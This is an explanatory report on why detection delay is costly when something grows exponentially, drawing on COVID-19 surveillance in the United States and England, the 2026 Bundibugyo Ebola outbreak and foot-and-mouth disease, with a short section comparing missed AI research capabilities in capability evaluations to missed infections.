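# Detection Delay Under Exponential Growth: Epidemic Surveillance and the Assessment of AI Research Capability

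## Why does late detection cost more when something grows exponentially?

Detection delay is the time between the start of a process, or its crossing of a set level, and the moment an observer recognises it. When a leak fills a cellar by a fixed amount each day, a week of delay adds a week's worth of water. A process that grows in proportion to its own size multiplies during that week, so whoever responds at the end of it faces a problem several times as large. Infectious disease, which can grow this way because each infected person can infect others, is the best-studied example. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be another, since the companies that build AI systems now use them to help build the next ones. Judging whether the two cases are alike requires evidence from both fields.

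### How fast an outbreak grows

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. The growth rate, r, measures how fast it rises per day. The quantity doubles in a time T = ln(2)/r, where ln(2) is about 0.693, so a growth rate of 0.173 per day means a doubling time of 4 days. In *The R value and growth rate* (2022), the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) explains the growth rate as roughly the percentage change in infections from one day to the next, but warns that this approximation fails when growth is very fast. At a growth rate of 0.173, the approximation is still close, giving a daily rise of 17% when the actual rise is 19%.

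Public discussion of COVID-19 focused more on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new infections caused by one infected person. An outbreak grows when R is above 1, but R alone doesn't show how fast it grows. The Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) illustrates this with HIV, which has an R of around 2 in some populations, and influenza, which has an R of around 1.3. Influenza still spreads much faster because one infection leads to the next within days, while HIV takes months or years.

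Converting R to a growth rate, r, requires the generation time, which is the interval between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. The Royal Society's approximation for early in an outbreak is r = (R − 1)/generation time. If every infection followed the last after exactly one generation time, the relation would be R = e^(r × generation time), which *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses for two mosquito-borne viruses. With a doubling time of 4 days and a generation time of 5 days, the first formula gives an R of 1.9 and the second an R of 2.4. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) found that a growth rate of 0.25 per day was compatible with values of R from 2 to 5, depending mainly on how much transmission happens before symptoms appear. They conclude that the growth rate and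 the delay before detection are better guides than R to the timing of a response.

Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) point out in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* that daily case counts are noisy and must be smoothed before r can be estimated, and that the choice of smoothing can amount to the same kind of assumption that R requires. R also shows how much transmission must be prevented. If R is 2, an outbreak of any disease will shrink only if measures prevent more than half of all transmission. R is therefore the better measure of how strong a response has to be, while the doubling time is more useful for deciding how long it can wait.

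Cumulative incidence is the share of a population that an infection has reached so far. Designers of surveillance systems judge a design by how high cumulative incidence will be when the system detects the infection.

### Two delays, one exponent

After an outbreak is recognised, someone still has to confirm the finding, decide what to do, and find the staff and supplies to do it. The response delay is the time between recognition and when countermeasures take effect. The outbreak keeps growing during this delay, as it does during the detection delay.

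Let N0 be the number of infections when the clock starts. After one doubling time there are 2 × N0, after two there are 4 × N0, and after any number of days t there have been t/T doublings. Setting t equal to the two delays together gives the size of the outbreak at the moment of response:

N = N0 × 2^((detection delay + response delay)/T)

The formula applies to new infections per day and to the number of people currently infected. After the first few doublings, it also applies to the total number of infections so far, because all three rise at the same rate during steady exponential growth.

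An example outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every 4 days. In *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), the epidemiologist gave a doubling time of 3.7 to 4.2 days for Britain in mid-March 2020. The table adds a faster and a much slower outbreak for comparison.

| Total delay | 100 infections become (T = 4 days) | Factor, T = 4 days | Factor, T = 3 days | Factor, T = 17 days |
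|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 336 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 14 days | 1,131 | 11 | 25 | 1.8 |
| 21 days | 3,805 | 38 | 128 | 2.4 |

The outbreak grows 3.4-fold each week, so it adds 236 infections in the first week, 795 in the second and 2,674 in the third. The twenty-first day alone adds about 600, compared with 19 on the first day.

The table also shows that the effect of a delay depends on the doubling time. UKHSA's last published estimates, from December 2022, described transmission two to three weeks earlier, because people take time to fall ill and reach hospital. Infections in England were then growing by at most 4% a day, a doubling time of about 17 days, so in three weeks they could slightly more than double. With a doubling time of 4 days, they would grow 11- to 38-fold in two to three weeks.

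The delays in detection and response add together in the exponent, so a day saved in either has the same effect. At a doubling time of 4 days, it leaves the outbreak 16% smaller. Money spent on earlier detection is wasted if the days gained are lost in the response, which can happen even when the response has a firm target. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic among British livestock, officials recorded the hour at which they finished culling each infected farm. Tao, Probert and colleagues (2021) used these records in *Causes of delayed outbreak responses and their impacts on epidemic spread*. They calculated that before the epidemic peaked in late March, culling was complete an average of 2.67 days after infection was reported. Disposing of the carcasses, which can still spread the virus, took another 3.45 days. From 1 April the government demanded culling within 24 hours. The average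 time for culling fell to 1.46 days, still longer than the target, and the average for disposal fell to 1.8 days.

The formula doesn't show that the detection delay returns after the response has begun, because the effect of a measure has to show up in the same slow data. Pellis and colleagues added the time from infection to symptoms and the time from symptoms to hospital, and got nine days or more everywhere they looked except Singapore. Confirmed cases in Europe were doubling about every three days before strong measures began, so cases could grow eightfold before anyone could tell whether a measure was working. A government that tightens its rules one step at a time and waits to see each result faces this delay every time.

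### What a more sensitive test gains

A more sensitive test can detect an outbreak earlier. Suppose a surveillance system raises the alarm when infections reach a threshold C. An outbreak that starts with N0 infections and doubles every T days reaches C after T × log2(C/N0) days, where log2(C/N0) is the number of doublings needed. A test that works at one tenth of the prevalence (the share of people infected at a given moment) lowers the threshold to C/10. The alarm then comes T × log2(10) days earlier, which is about 3.3 doublings, or about 13 days if the doubling time is 4 days.

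Making a test ten times as sensitive brings detection forward by 13 days, whether the original test was crude or excellent. A hundredfold improvement gains 27 days. The time gained grows only logarithmically with sensitivity, which is discouraging for an expensive technology.

In *Simulating detection of COVID-19 with wastewater MGS*, Rice (2025) estimated when a proposed network sampling American sewage would have detected the COVID-19 virus if the network had existed in 2020. Metagenomic sequencing (MGS) reads the genetic material in a sample without looking for one particular virus. The simulated network had a budget of $10 million a year, took samples every day at five or ten sites, and counted the virus as detected after finding five fragments of its genome. Infections started from a single case and doubled every 3.88 days, a rate Rice fitted to published estimates for January and February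 2020. At the baseline sensitivity, detection came between 20 and 23 February. With ten times the sensitivity, it came between 8 and 10 February, a gain of 12 or 13 days, compared with the 12.9 days predicted by the formula.

This agreement shows that random sampling has little effect on how well the rule holds, but it doesn't independently prove the formula, because the simulated epidemic is built to grow exponentially. Rice presents the result as a very rough answer, and the simulation treats the United States as one evenly mixed population.

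The improvement looks much better when measured in people infected instead of days. Rice's figures for cumulative incidence correspond to between 11,000 and 19,000 infected Americans at detection with the baseline system, and between 1,300 and 1,900 with the more sensitive one. A tenfold gain in sensitivity makes detection less than two weeks earlier, but it leaves an outbreak roughly one tenth the size, provided that the response follows detection just as quickly.

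That condition matters because sensitive methods are often slow. In Rice's simulation, shipping, laboratory work, sequencing and computation took five or six days from sample to result. At a doubling time of 3.88 days, the outbreak grows by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9 in that time. A test with ten times the sensitivity that returned its results 13 days later would detect the outbreak no sooner.

The same logarithmic relationship applies to hospital beds, vaccine stocks and every other fixed reserve. Pellis and colleagues observe that doubling a country's hospital capacity, an extreme effort, would gain three days, which is one doubling time.

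### When cost follows size, and when it does not

The formula gives only the number of infections. If each infection causes about the same expected harm and takes about the same effort to control, total harm and effort are proportional to that number, and a two-week delay in the example multiplies both by 11. This is a fair first approximation for many outbreaks, but harm and effort can also grow faster or slower than the number of infections.

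Cost rises faster than size when the response runs out of capacity. The standard example is contact tracing, in which health workers find and isolate the people a patient may have infected. A team can trace only so many contacts a day. Beyond that limit, untraced contacts infect others and the backlog grows. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021) modelled this in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, with figures based on Germany. They simulated the arrival of 4,000 undetected infections, most of them within a week, as if from returning holidaymakers. The outbreak came back under control when tracing could keep up with as many as 718 new cases a day nationwide, but when the limit was 470, the influx overwhelmed tracing and spread accelerated. Slow growth could also overwhelm tracing. When people became slightly less careful, cases rose slowly for about 100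 days, then steeply once tracing reached its limit.

All three models agree that spread accelerates once an outbreak exceeds the capacity for testing and tracing, but they differ on how abrupt this tipping point is. In the simulations of *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, testing and tracing suppressed an outbreak with an initial reproduction number of 2.3, and almost nobody caught the disease. At 2.7, the outbreak looked much the same at first, but it eventually exhausted the tests and infected about half the population. *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine under limited capacities* reports only a moderate acceleration in its main example, but still describes the harm from limited capacity as far from negligible. The strength of the effect evidently depends on how the limit is modelled. Contreras and colleagues treat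 it as a hard cap, which favours a sharp break.

The foot-and-mouth records come from an actual epidemic and are less tidy. Over the whole of 2001, every ten additional farms awaiting a cull were associated with a 13% fall in the daily culling rate. A late start therefore created a queue, which slowed later responses further. Before 1 April, however, culling sped up as the queue grew. Tao and colleagues suspect that officials reacted slowly while reports were scarce, so that awareness limited the response in the early weeks and capacity did so only later.

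*Simulation of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Spread and Effects of Mitigation Strategies* modelled epidemics in Denmark, with the disease spreading undetected for 21 days in the standard scenario. In epidemics that began in large dairy or pig herds, detecting the disease a week earlier reduced the number of infected farms by 79% and economic losses by 42%. Detecting it a week later raised the number of infected farms by 929% and losses by 400%. The extra week therefore made the epidemic about ten times as large and the losses five times as large. Losses may have grown less than the epidemic partly because some costs, such as a halt to trade, arise with the first few infected farms and depend little on how many follow.

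Growth also cannot continue forever. In a country of 66 million people, 100 infections doubling every 4 days would reach everyone in 77 days, and real epidemics slow down well before that. As people recover and become immune, fewer remain to infect, and R falls. By the Royal Society's rule of thumb, an epidemic with an initial R of 2.5 starts to shrink once 60% of the population is immune. Near that point, another week of delay adds far less harm than the formula predicts, because most of the harm has already happened. More generally, the harm from delay levels off when total harm has a limit or growth is slowing on its own. The formula describes the early phase, when detection matters most.

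Late detection can also lead to stricter countermeasures. Van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, simulated governments that tighten and relax restrictions according to what they measure. One version relied on hospital occupancy, which lags infections by 14 days, and another on fast public testing, with a lag of 2 days. The shorter lag reduced both the total number of cases and the average severity of the restrictions. Acting early on a false alarm also does harm, which the formula does not include. According to Ferguson, nobody in Britain formally weighed the consequences of over-reacting against those of under-reacting in the first months of 2020.

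### The corresponding terms for AI

Capability evaluations are the AI counterpart of epidemic surveillance. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, and a developer or government uses it to decide whether the system has reached a level that calls for safeguards. Just as a swab from an infected person can come back clean, an evaluation can produce a false negative by finding the system incapable of something it can do.

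One common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a time horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes for the most advanced model at the time of writing, but at a success rate of 80%. The same model's horizon at 50% would be longer, so the success rate has to be given with the figure. Any such figure also goes out of date quickly.

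The capability that matters most for the comparison with epidemics is AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do part or all of the work of developing new AI systems. Chan and colleagues divide that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out every step. Chan and colleagues treat capability evaluations as leading indicators of how far automation could go, though they note that existing tests focus on software engineering and largely omit the choice of ideas.

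Automated research could create a feedback loop in which AI systems find improvements that lead to more capable AI systems, which then find further improvements. Chan and colleagues describe this loop as possible, though evidence for it was limited when they wrote. They say that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of putting new tools to use could dampen it.

The claim to be tested is that a missed capability may compound if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose this feedback loop is strong and an evaluation misses a research capability that has crossed the level of concern. The developer carries on without added safeguards, and the undetected capability helps to build the next system, which helps to build the one after. By the time a later test detects the problem, the developer has to find safeguards for something well beyond what the first test missed. How far beyond depends on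 the delay divided by the doubling time, as in an outbreak. If the loop is weak, a false negative is still a mistake, but the problem does not grow merely because nobody has noticed it.

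## How do outbreaks grow for weeks or months before anyone sees them?

A new outbreak is hard to see because it starts small. A few dozen infected people do not fill a city's hospitals, and most of them look like patients with influenza or malaria. Laboratory tests can distinguish these diseases, but someone has to decide whom to test and what to test for. Official case counts depend on those decisions as well as on the size of the outbreak. In the United States in early 2020, and in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) in the spring of 2026, outbreaks grew for weeks while official counts showed little or no sign of them.

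### A rule that tested only travellers and contacts

The first confirmed American case of COVID-19 was a traveller who returned from Wuhan, China, on 15 January 2020 and visited a clinic north of Seattle four days later. Until 27 February, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prioritized testing for people who had travelled from an affected area or had contact with a known case. Doctors did not routinely test anyone else with a cough and a fever.

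With few tests available, this was a reasonable way to find infected travellers. Someone just back from Wuhan was far more likely to have the virus than someone with the same cough who had never left Seattle. But the rule could not show whether the virus was already spreading locally. Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States* that any local infections stemming from a missed traveller would have gone unnoticed. Between 19 January and 27 February the United States reported 59 cases, all with a history of travel or of contact with a known case. These figures suggested that the virus was arriving without spreading. But they would have been much the same however many other people were infected, because the rule excluded those people from testing.

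Washington State's first case without such a link was identified on 28 February. Bedford, Greninger and colleagues (2020), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*, used viral genomes to estimate how long the virus had been spreading by then. The COVID-19 virus picks up about two mutations a month, and viruses that share mutations usually share an ancestor, so researchers can arrange genomes into a family tree. Bedford and colleagues compared 455 genomes from Washington, sampled up to 15 March, with 493 from around the world. Of the Washington genomes, 384 (84%) belonged to one branch, which descended from viruses circulating in China. The most likely explanation is a single introduction followed by local spread. They used the small differences within the branch to estimate that its last common ancestor existed around 2 February, with a 95% interval from 22 January to 10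 February. The branch doubled in size every 3.4 days (2.6 to 4.6).

The virus had therefore been circulating around Seattle for three to six weeks before anyone found it in a person who had not travelled. At a doubling time of 3.4 days, the outbreak would grow 200-fold in the 26 days from 2 to 28 February. It would grow 39-fold if it started on the latest date in the interval, and about 1,900-fold if it started on the earliest. The 19-day uncertainty about the start date therefore makes the outbreak's estimated size uncertain by a factor of almost fifty.

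The genomes do not show who started the chain. The first known patient's virus looks like an ancestor of the whole branch, which would mean the infection escaped from a case officials knew about. But viruses from British Columbia fall between that patient's virus and the rest, so a different traveller with a closely related infection may have brought it in. The virus mutates about once every 15 days but passes to a new person every 4 to 8 days, so several people in a row can carry viruses with identical genomes. Either way, officials missed the spread that followed because of the testing rule. The rule also covered only travel to China until 24 February, while a second, later branch of 39 Washington viruses came from Europe.

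### What the Seattle swabs could have shown

The Seattle Flu Study offers a rare check on what broader testing would have found. It collected swabs from people with respiratory illness, some left over from routine clinical tests and others from volunteers. Bedford and colleagues report results for 10,382 swabs taken between 1 January and 15 March 2020. All 5,270 taken up to 20 February were negative. The first positive swab was taken on 21 February, and 65 of the 5,112 taken from that day on were positive. The laboratory tested the swabs some time after they were taken, so the series reconstructs what someone could have known at the time.

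If the project had tested every swab on the day it arrived, it would have found local spread about a week before 28 February. With infections doubling every 3.4 days, the outbreak would then have been about a quarter of the size it reached by 28 February. Testing on this scale probably would not have found it much earlier. Bedford and colleagues estimate that 1.1% of swabs were positive on 1 March. If that share had been doubling every 3.4 days, it was about 1 in 570 on 21 February and 1 in 2,400 a week earlier. The project averaged about 100 swabs a day before 21 February and 200 a day afterwards, so finding a positive swab in mid-February would have taken luck.

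The testing rule explains only part of the delay in Seattle, because for the first two or three weeks there was so little virus that even a broad testing programme would have missed it. Bedford and colleagues estimated that about one person in 2,000 was infected on 1 March, though they warn that the share of positive swabs is hard to convert into a share of the population.

### When infections outgrow the tests

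The United States could not have tested much more widely in February anyway. The CDC had designed its own test, and early that month it began sending kits to state and local public health laboratories. When the laboratories checked the kits, many got positive signals from samples that contained no virus, mainly because of a fault in one of the test's three components. Most laboratories had to send their samples to the CDC in Atlanta until the last days of the month, when the CDC let them leave that component out. Because the laboratories caught the fault before relying on the kits, the harm came from the lack of testing rather than from false positives.

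A shortage of tests does more damage in a growing outbreak than in a steady one. Suppose that laboratories can find a fixed number of infections a day, D, while new infections grow as N0 × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. The detected share is then D/(N0 × 2^(t/T)), which halves every T days. With a doubling time of 4 days, the share falls to 1/128 of its starting value in four weeks, but the daily count of detected infections stays flat, so an official who watches only that count won't see the outbreak growing.

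Perkins and colleagues estimated what share of local infections with symptoms was detected. They simulated chains of infection that began with travellers, using values of R centred on 2.7, and fitted the simulations to the 39 deaths from local infections that the country had reported by 12 March. They compared the simulated number of people falling ill each day with the number of reported cases. The detected share fell during February as infections outpaced testing, reaching a low of 1.5% on the 24th. It stayed below 10% for about a month but had risen to 18% by 12 March, when laboratories were running many more tests.

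The intervals around these figures are very wide. For 24 February, the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 46.5%, so surveillance may have been finding anywhere from one infection in a thousand to almost one in two. For 12 March, it covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. The intervals are this wide because the model estimated the whole epidemic from one number, 39 deaths, and a small change in R compounds over ten weeks of growth. The starting point of the February decline is also an assumption, because the model began by treating every detected share as equally likely. The evidence for the mechanism is better than the evidence for any particular percentage, because the estimated share rose almost exactly in step with the number of tests between 24 February and 12 March.

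Some results hold up despite the uncertainty. By 12 March the United States had reported 1,514 local cases, but the median simulation had 108,689 local infections, and 82.5% of simulations had more than 10,000. Perkins and colleagues also made an estimate by assuming, as an analyst at the time might have, that surveillance caught local infections as often as imported ones. That gave only 6,050 infections, one eighteenth of the median. Testing was aimed at travellers, so their detection rate was a poor guide to the rate for everyone else.

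Another model, calibrated on different evidence (infected travellers from China), gives a similar picture. It simulated spread among more than 3,200 population centres around the world, linked by flights and commuting. It implies that by 8 March surveillance had detected 0.9% of infections in the United States (90% interval 0.1% to 3.5%) and 3.5% in Europe (0.4% to 9%). These figures include infections without symptoms, which the percentages from Perkins and colleagues leave out. Dividing their 1,514 reported cases by their median estimate of 108,689 infections gives 1.4%, close to the other model's US figure. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are only partly independent because both models assume an early R of between two and three.

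### A test for the wrong virus

In the DRC, officials suspected Ebola early and tested for it, but the test could not detect the virus that was spreading. Ebola is an often fatal disease that people catch through contact with the body fluids of the sick or the dead. Several related viruses cause it, and most large epidemics have involved the species once known as Zaire ebolavirus. The 2026 outbreak involves Bundibugyo virus, which had caused only two known outbreaks before, in Uganda in 2007 and in the DRC in 2012.

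According to Michigan Public's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough* (2026), deaths in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo began to worry health officials in mid-April. They sent samples to the laboratory in Bunia, the capital of Ituri Province, where the first tested negative on 30 April and more tested negative in May. Officials eventually sent samples to the national biomedical research institute in Kinshasa, more than 1,000 kilometres away. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reports that on 14 May the institute found an ebolavirus other than Zaire in 8 of 13 samples. The government declared the outbreak the next day. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) instead states that health workers collected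 the initial samples on 5 May.

The Bunia laboratory used GeneXpert, an automated machine that searches a sample for particular stretches of a virus's genetic material. Its Ebola test recognises only the Zaire species. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026), a briefing from Médecins Sans Frontières, explains how the region came to depend on it. Manufacturers developed most portable Ebola tests during or after epidemics of the Zaire species, when money was available, and funding declined once those epidemics ended. GeneXpert also accepts only its own manufacturer's kits, so nobody else could supply a Bundibugyo test for the machines already in place. Broader tests existed, but they needed a well-equipped laboratory, trained staff and a reliable way of moving samples.

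Repeating a test helps when it misses infections at random. If one test misses 20% of infections, two miss 4% and three miss less than 1%. Repetition does not help if the test targets the wrong virus and cannot detect the one present, because every repeat gives the same false negative. The second round of negative results from Bunia therefore added no information about Bundibugyo, although it seemed to confirm the first.

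The virus had also been spreading for some time before the first test. The early symptoms are fever, fatigue, muscle pain, headache and a sore throat, which the World Health Organization (WHO) says are hard to tell from those of malaria without a laboratory test. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that in August WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, said health workers had attributed some early cases to malaria and typhoid. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention blamed a "critically low initial index of clinical suspicion" among local health workers, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026). That criticism seems fair for March and early April, but hardly for the end of April, when local officials did suspect Ebola but the test came back negative.

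The growth rate gives a rough idea of how much each failure contributed. *Ebolaviruses, transmission and Bundibugyo* (Pačes and Liegertová, 2026) summarises an analysis of 139 genomes by the Kinshasa institute and its partners, which estimated a doubling time of 11.7 days (95% interval 6.8 to 17.5 days). At that rate, the outbreak grew 2.3-fold in the 14 days between the first negative results and the detection in Kinshasa. If it began in mid-March, it had already grown about 15-fold before anyone tested for it. More doublings therefore happened during the misdiagnoses than during the delay caused by the wrong test. But more than half of all infections up to 14 May would have happened in those last two weeks, when the right test might have led to some of them being prevented.

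Once laboratories had a working test, the outbreak exceeded their testing capacity. Akem and Oben report that by 27 May the DRC had 125 confirmed and 906 suspected cases, and that 126 of the 774 samples collected were still untested. They cite modelling from Imperial College London that put the true number of cases by 17 May at 400 to 800. They do not treat a slowdown in confirmed cases as proof that control measures are working, because a laboratory backlog produces the same slowdown.

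Testing did catch up after an expansion over the summer, and Pačes and Liegertová give a capacity of more than 2,000 tests a day across ten laboratories in the affected provinces. The latest count in WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), for 2 December, is 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths in eight provinces. Even with more testing, individual patients still came to light late. In a bulletin with figures to 6 October, WHO reported that 264 of the 372 most recent deaths had happened in communities, not in treatment centres, which it took as a sign of continuing delays in recognising the illness and reaching care. Every such patient can infect relatives and neighbours before health workers know of the case.

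### When did the Ebola outbreak begin?

The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April. If the outbreak had started with that case, the detection delay would have been 20 days. Five days after the declaration, however, WHO said the outbreak had probably begun two months earlier (Reuters, 2026). On 10 August Janabi moved the date back to February, citing genetic sequencing, but news agencies differed on how firmly he had said this. ABC News carried a report that the outbreak "started in February", while Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February* (2026) reported him saying only that it may have begun as early as that month.

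Evidence about when the outbreak began comes from the family tree of the viral genomes and from simulations. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the CDC, simulated outbreaks that each began with one person infected by an animal. They kept those with a given number of deaths by 24 May and a first death no later than 24 April, and looked at when these had started. The real number of deaths was uncertain, since the DRC had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected, so they repeated the exercise for 50, 100 and 200 deaths.

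| Evidence | Event dated | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known patient | Onset of symptoms | 24 April | |
| 139 genomes, summarised by Pačes and Liegertová | Last common ancestor of the sampled viruses | 8 or 15 March, depending on the model | Early February to April |
| Mooring and colleagues, 50 deaths | First human infection | 19 February | 1 February to 8 March |
| Mooring and colleagues, 100 deaths | First human infection | 8 February | 21 January to 27 February |
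| Mooring and colleagues, 200 deaths | First human infection | 29 January | 9 January to 18 February |

The ranges for Mooring and colleagues cover only the middle half of their simulations, so the full uncertainty is larger. Each doubling of the assumed deaths moves the estimated start back by 10 or 11 days. Under exponential growth, this shift should be about one doubling time, and it is close to the doubling time of 11.7 days estimated from the genomes.

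The estimates in the table conflict less than they seem to, because they date different events. A family tree reaches back only to the last common ancestor of the sampled viruses. If the earliest chains of infection died out or went unsampled, the first human infection came before that ancestor. An ancestor in mid-March is therefore compatible with a first infection in February. Pačes and Liegertová call a February start credible but unproven, which seems right. The published genomes support that date less directly than Janabi's statement suggests. A start in late April is much harder to defend, given how large the outbreak was when the laboratory in Kinshasa first confirmed it.

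Reports from the area also point to an earlier start. A Red Cross report quoted by allAfrica describes widespread fear in and around the mining town of Mongbwalu from 30 March, after a series of deaths with high fever, nosebleeds and vomiting. Nobody has shown that Bundibugyo virus caused those deaths. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) reports that WHO received its first alert about an unknown illness there on 5 May. By then, four health workers had died within four days.

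An earlier start also makes an outbreak harder to control. In the simulations of Mooring and colleagues, isolating 70% of patients from 24 May kept the outbreak below 10,000 cases by late August in 94% of runs if 50 people had died by then, but in only 58% if 200 had. They found no sign that the virus was unusually infectious. The high risk of a very large outbreak came mainly from how large the outbreak already was when it was first confirmed. Ebola has gone undeclared for months before. The West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the largest on record, began in December 2013, and the authorities declared it in March 2014.

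### What a negative result can rule out

In both countries, people took a lack of findings as a sign that there was nothing to find. A short calculation shows when that inference is sound. Suppose that a share p of the population is infected, and that a test detects a proportion s of the infections it meets. If a laboratory tests n randomly chosen people, the chance that every result is negative is (1 − s × p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

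p = 3/(n × s)

When every test in a survey comes back negative, the number of tests determines the highest prevalence that could plausibly have been missed. With a perfect test, 1,000 negative results make a prevalence above 0.3% unlikely, but a city of a million people could still have 3,000 infections.

For Seattle residents with no history of travel or contact, n was close to zero until the end of February, so the absence of confirmed cases among them set no useful limit on p. The Seattle Flu Study had a large n, but it collected most of its 5,270 negative swabs in weeks when there was little or no virus to find. The last 700 or so swabs before the first positive, collected over about a week, could have ruled out only an infected share above 0.4% among people with respiratory illness. The actual share at that point was probably below 0.2%.

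In Bunia, s was zero for Bundibugyo, so the negative results gave no information about that species, and testing more samples would not have helped. The results were good evidence against the Zaire species, but local authorities took them to mean that the illness was not Ebola at all, according to the Canadian news site CFJC Today. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads the Kinshasa institute, told reporters, "Our surveillance system didn't work."

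Bhadelia and colleagues, who run a disease-monitoring service at Boston University, found other investigations in the region that seemed to stop too soon. In March and April 2026, their service picked up four reports of Ebola-like illness, from two other provinces of the DRC and from Burundi and South Sudan. Tests in three of them were negative for the pathogens usually suspected, and no result became public for the fourth. Nobody has publicly reported a cause for any of them. Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that the clusters were part of the Bundibugyo outbreak, and one was far away, in Kasaï Province.

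The negative results from Bunia looked ordinary at the time, although in hindsight someone should have pursued them. Clusters of fever and bleeding are common in the region, most turn out to be familiar diseases, and many end on their own without a diagnosis. Bhadelia and colleagues note that the start of the Bundibugyo outbreak was unusual only because the cases kept increasing. Sending samples from every such cluster to a distant laboratory would take staff and transport that other patients need.

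Investigators in Burundi nevertheless kept looking for the cause of a cluster of 35 cases and five deaths near the Congolese border. After ruling out Ebola virus, Marburg virus and three other causes of haemorrhagic fever, they tested for more than 200 pathogens. When those tests were also negative, they sent samples to Kinshasa for metagenomic sequencing.

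## How much did a lost week cost in 2020, and how certain is the figure?

England's first lockdown is a well-studied case of the harm a week's delay can do. On 16 March 2020 the British government advised people to keep their distance from others and stay at home if someone in their household was ill. On 23 March it made staying at home compulsory. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, concluded in November 2025 that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. According to its *Module 2 Report*, this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure comes from a model, and critics have disputed both how certain it is and what it measures.

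### Moving a lockdown in a model

Researchers estimate the effect of the delay in March 2020 with a counterfactual simulation. They fit a model to the actual epidemic, change the date of the intervention, and run the model again with everything else the same.

The Inquiry's figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Neil Ferguson, who gave the estimate to the Inquiry, is a co-author. The model followed infections by age group through the general population, care homes and hospitals. The researchers fitted it separately to each of England's seven health service regions, using daily deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, swab tests and antibody surveys. The fitted reproduction number was 2.8 at the start of the epidemic and 0.68 halfway through the lockdown. The researchers then reran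 the model with the fall in transmission a week earlier.

With the actual dates, the model produced 48,600 deaths by 1 July. With the earlier dates it produced 25,600, a reduction of 47%, close to the Inquiry's 48%. The 95% interval for the lower figure is 15,900 to 38,400, or about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths than the central estimate for the actual dates. A further week of delay would have raised deaths to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700).

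Starting the lockdown a week earlier in March would have prevented far more deaths than extending it by two weeks. The extension would have prevented about 8,300 deaths up to 2 December, roughly a third as many, because by May there were far fewer infections left to prevent.

The estimate also covers only the first wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not claim that the UK's death toll for the whole pandemic, which had reached 227,000 by 2023, would have been lower. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures.

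### Why the estimates differ

The simple delay formula gives a larger reduction than 48%. If infections double every 4 days, they grow 3.4-fold in a week, so acting a week earlier should prevent 70% of them. Ferguson's range for the doubling time in mid-March, 3.7 to 4.2 days, gives reductions of 68 to 73%. Uncertainty about the doubling time therefore can't explain the lower figure, which would require a doubling time of about seven and a half days.

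A second English study produced a result very close to the formula's. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) estimated growth directly from confirmed cases, mostly from hospitals, without making assumptions about the reproduction number. Cases rose by about 21% a day at first, doubling every 3.6 days. Growth slowed to about 6% a day between 20 and 23 March, which they attribute to the voluntary measures. Cases began to fall between 3 and 7 April, by 3 or 4% a day. They estimated that moving both changes a week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases up to 1 June by 74%, and moving them two weeks earlier by 93%.

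Those results follow almost entirely from the initial growth rate. At 21% a day, cases grow 3.8-fold in seven days. If every later change also comes a week sooner, the epidemic follows the same course at 1/3.8 of the size, or 74% smaller.

Arnold and colleagues also estimated 34,000 fewer deaths, but this adds no separate evidence. They multiplied confirmed cases by a fixed ratio of deaths to cases, so deaths had to fall by the same 74%. They acknowledge that the measures would probably have had less effect in care homes, where shortages of protective equipment and transfers from hospitals drove the epidemic. They consider their estimate of 21,000 fewer hospital deaths more reliable.

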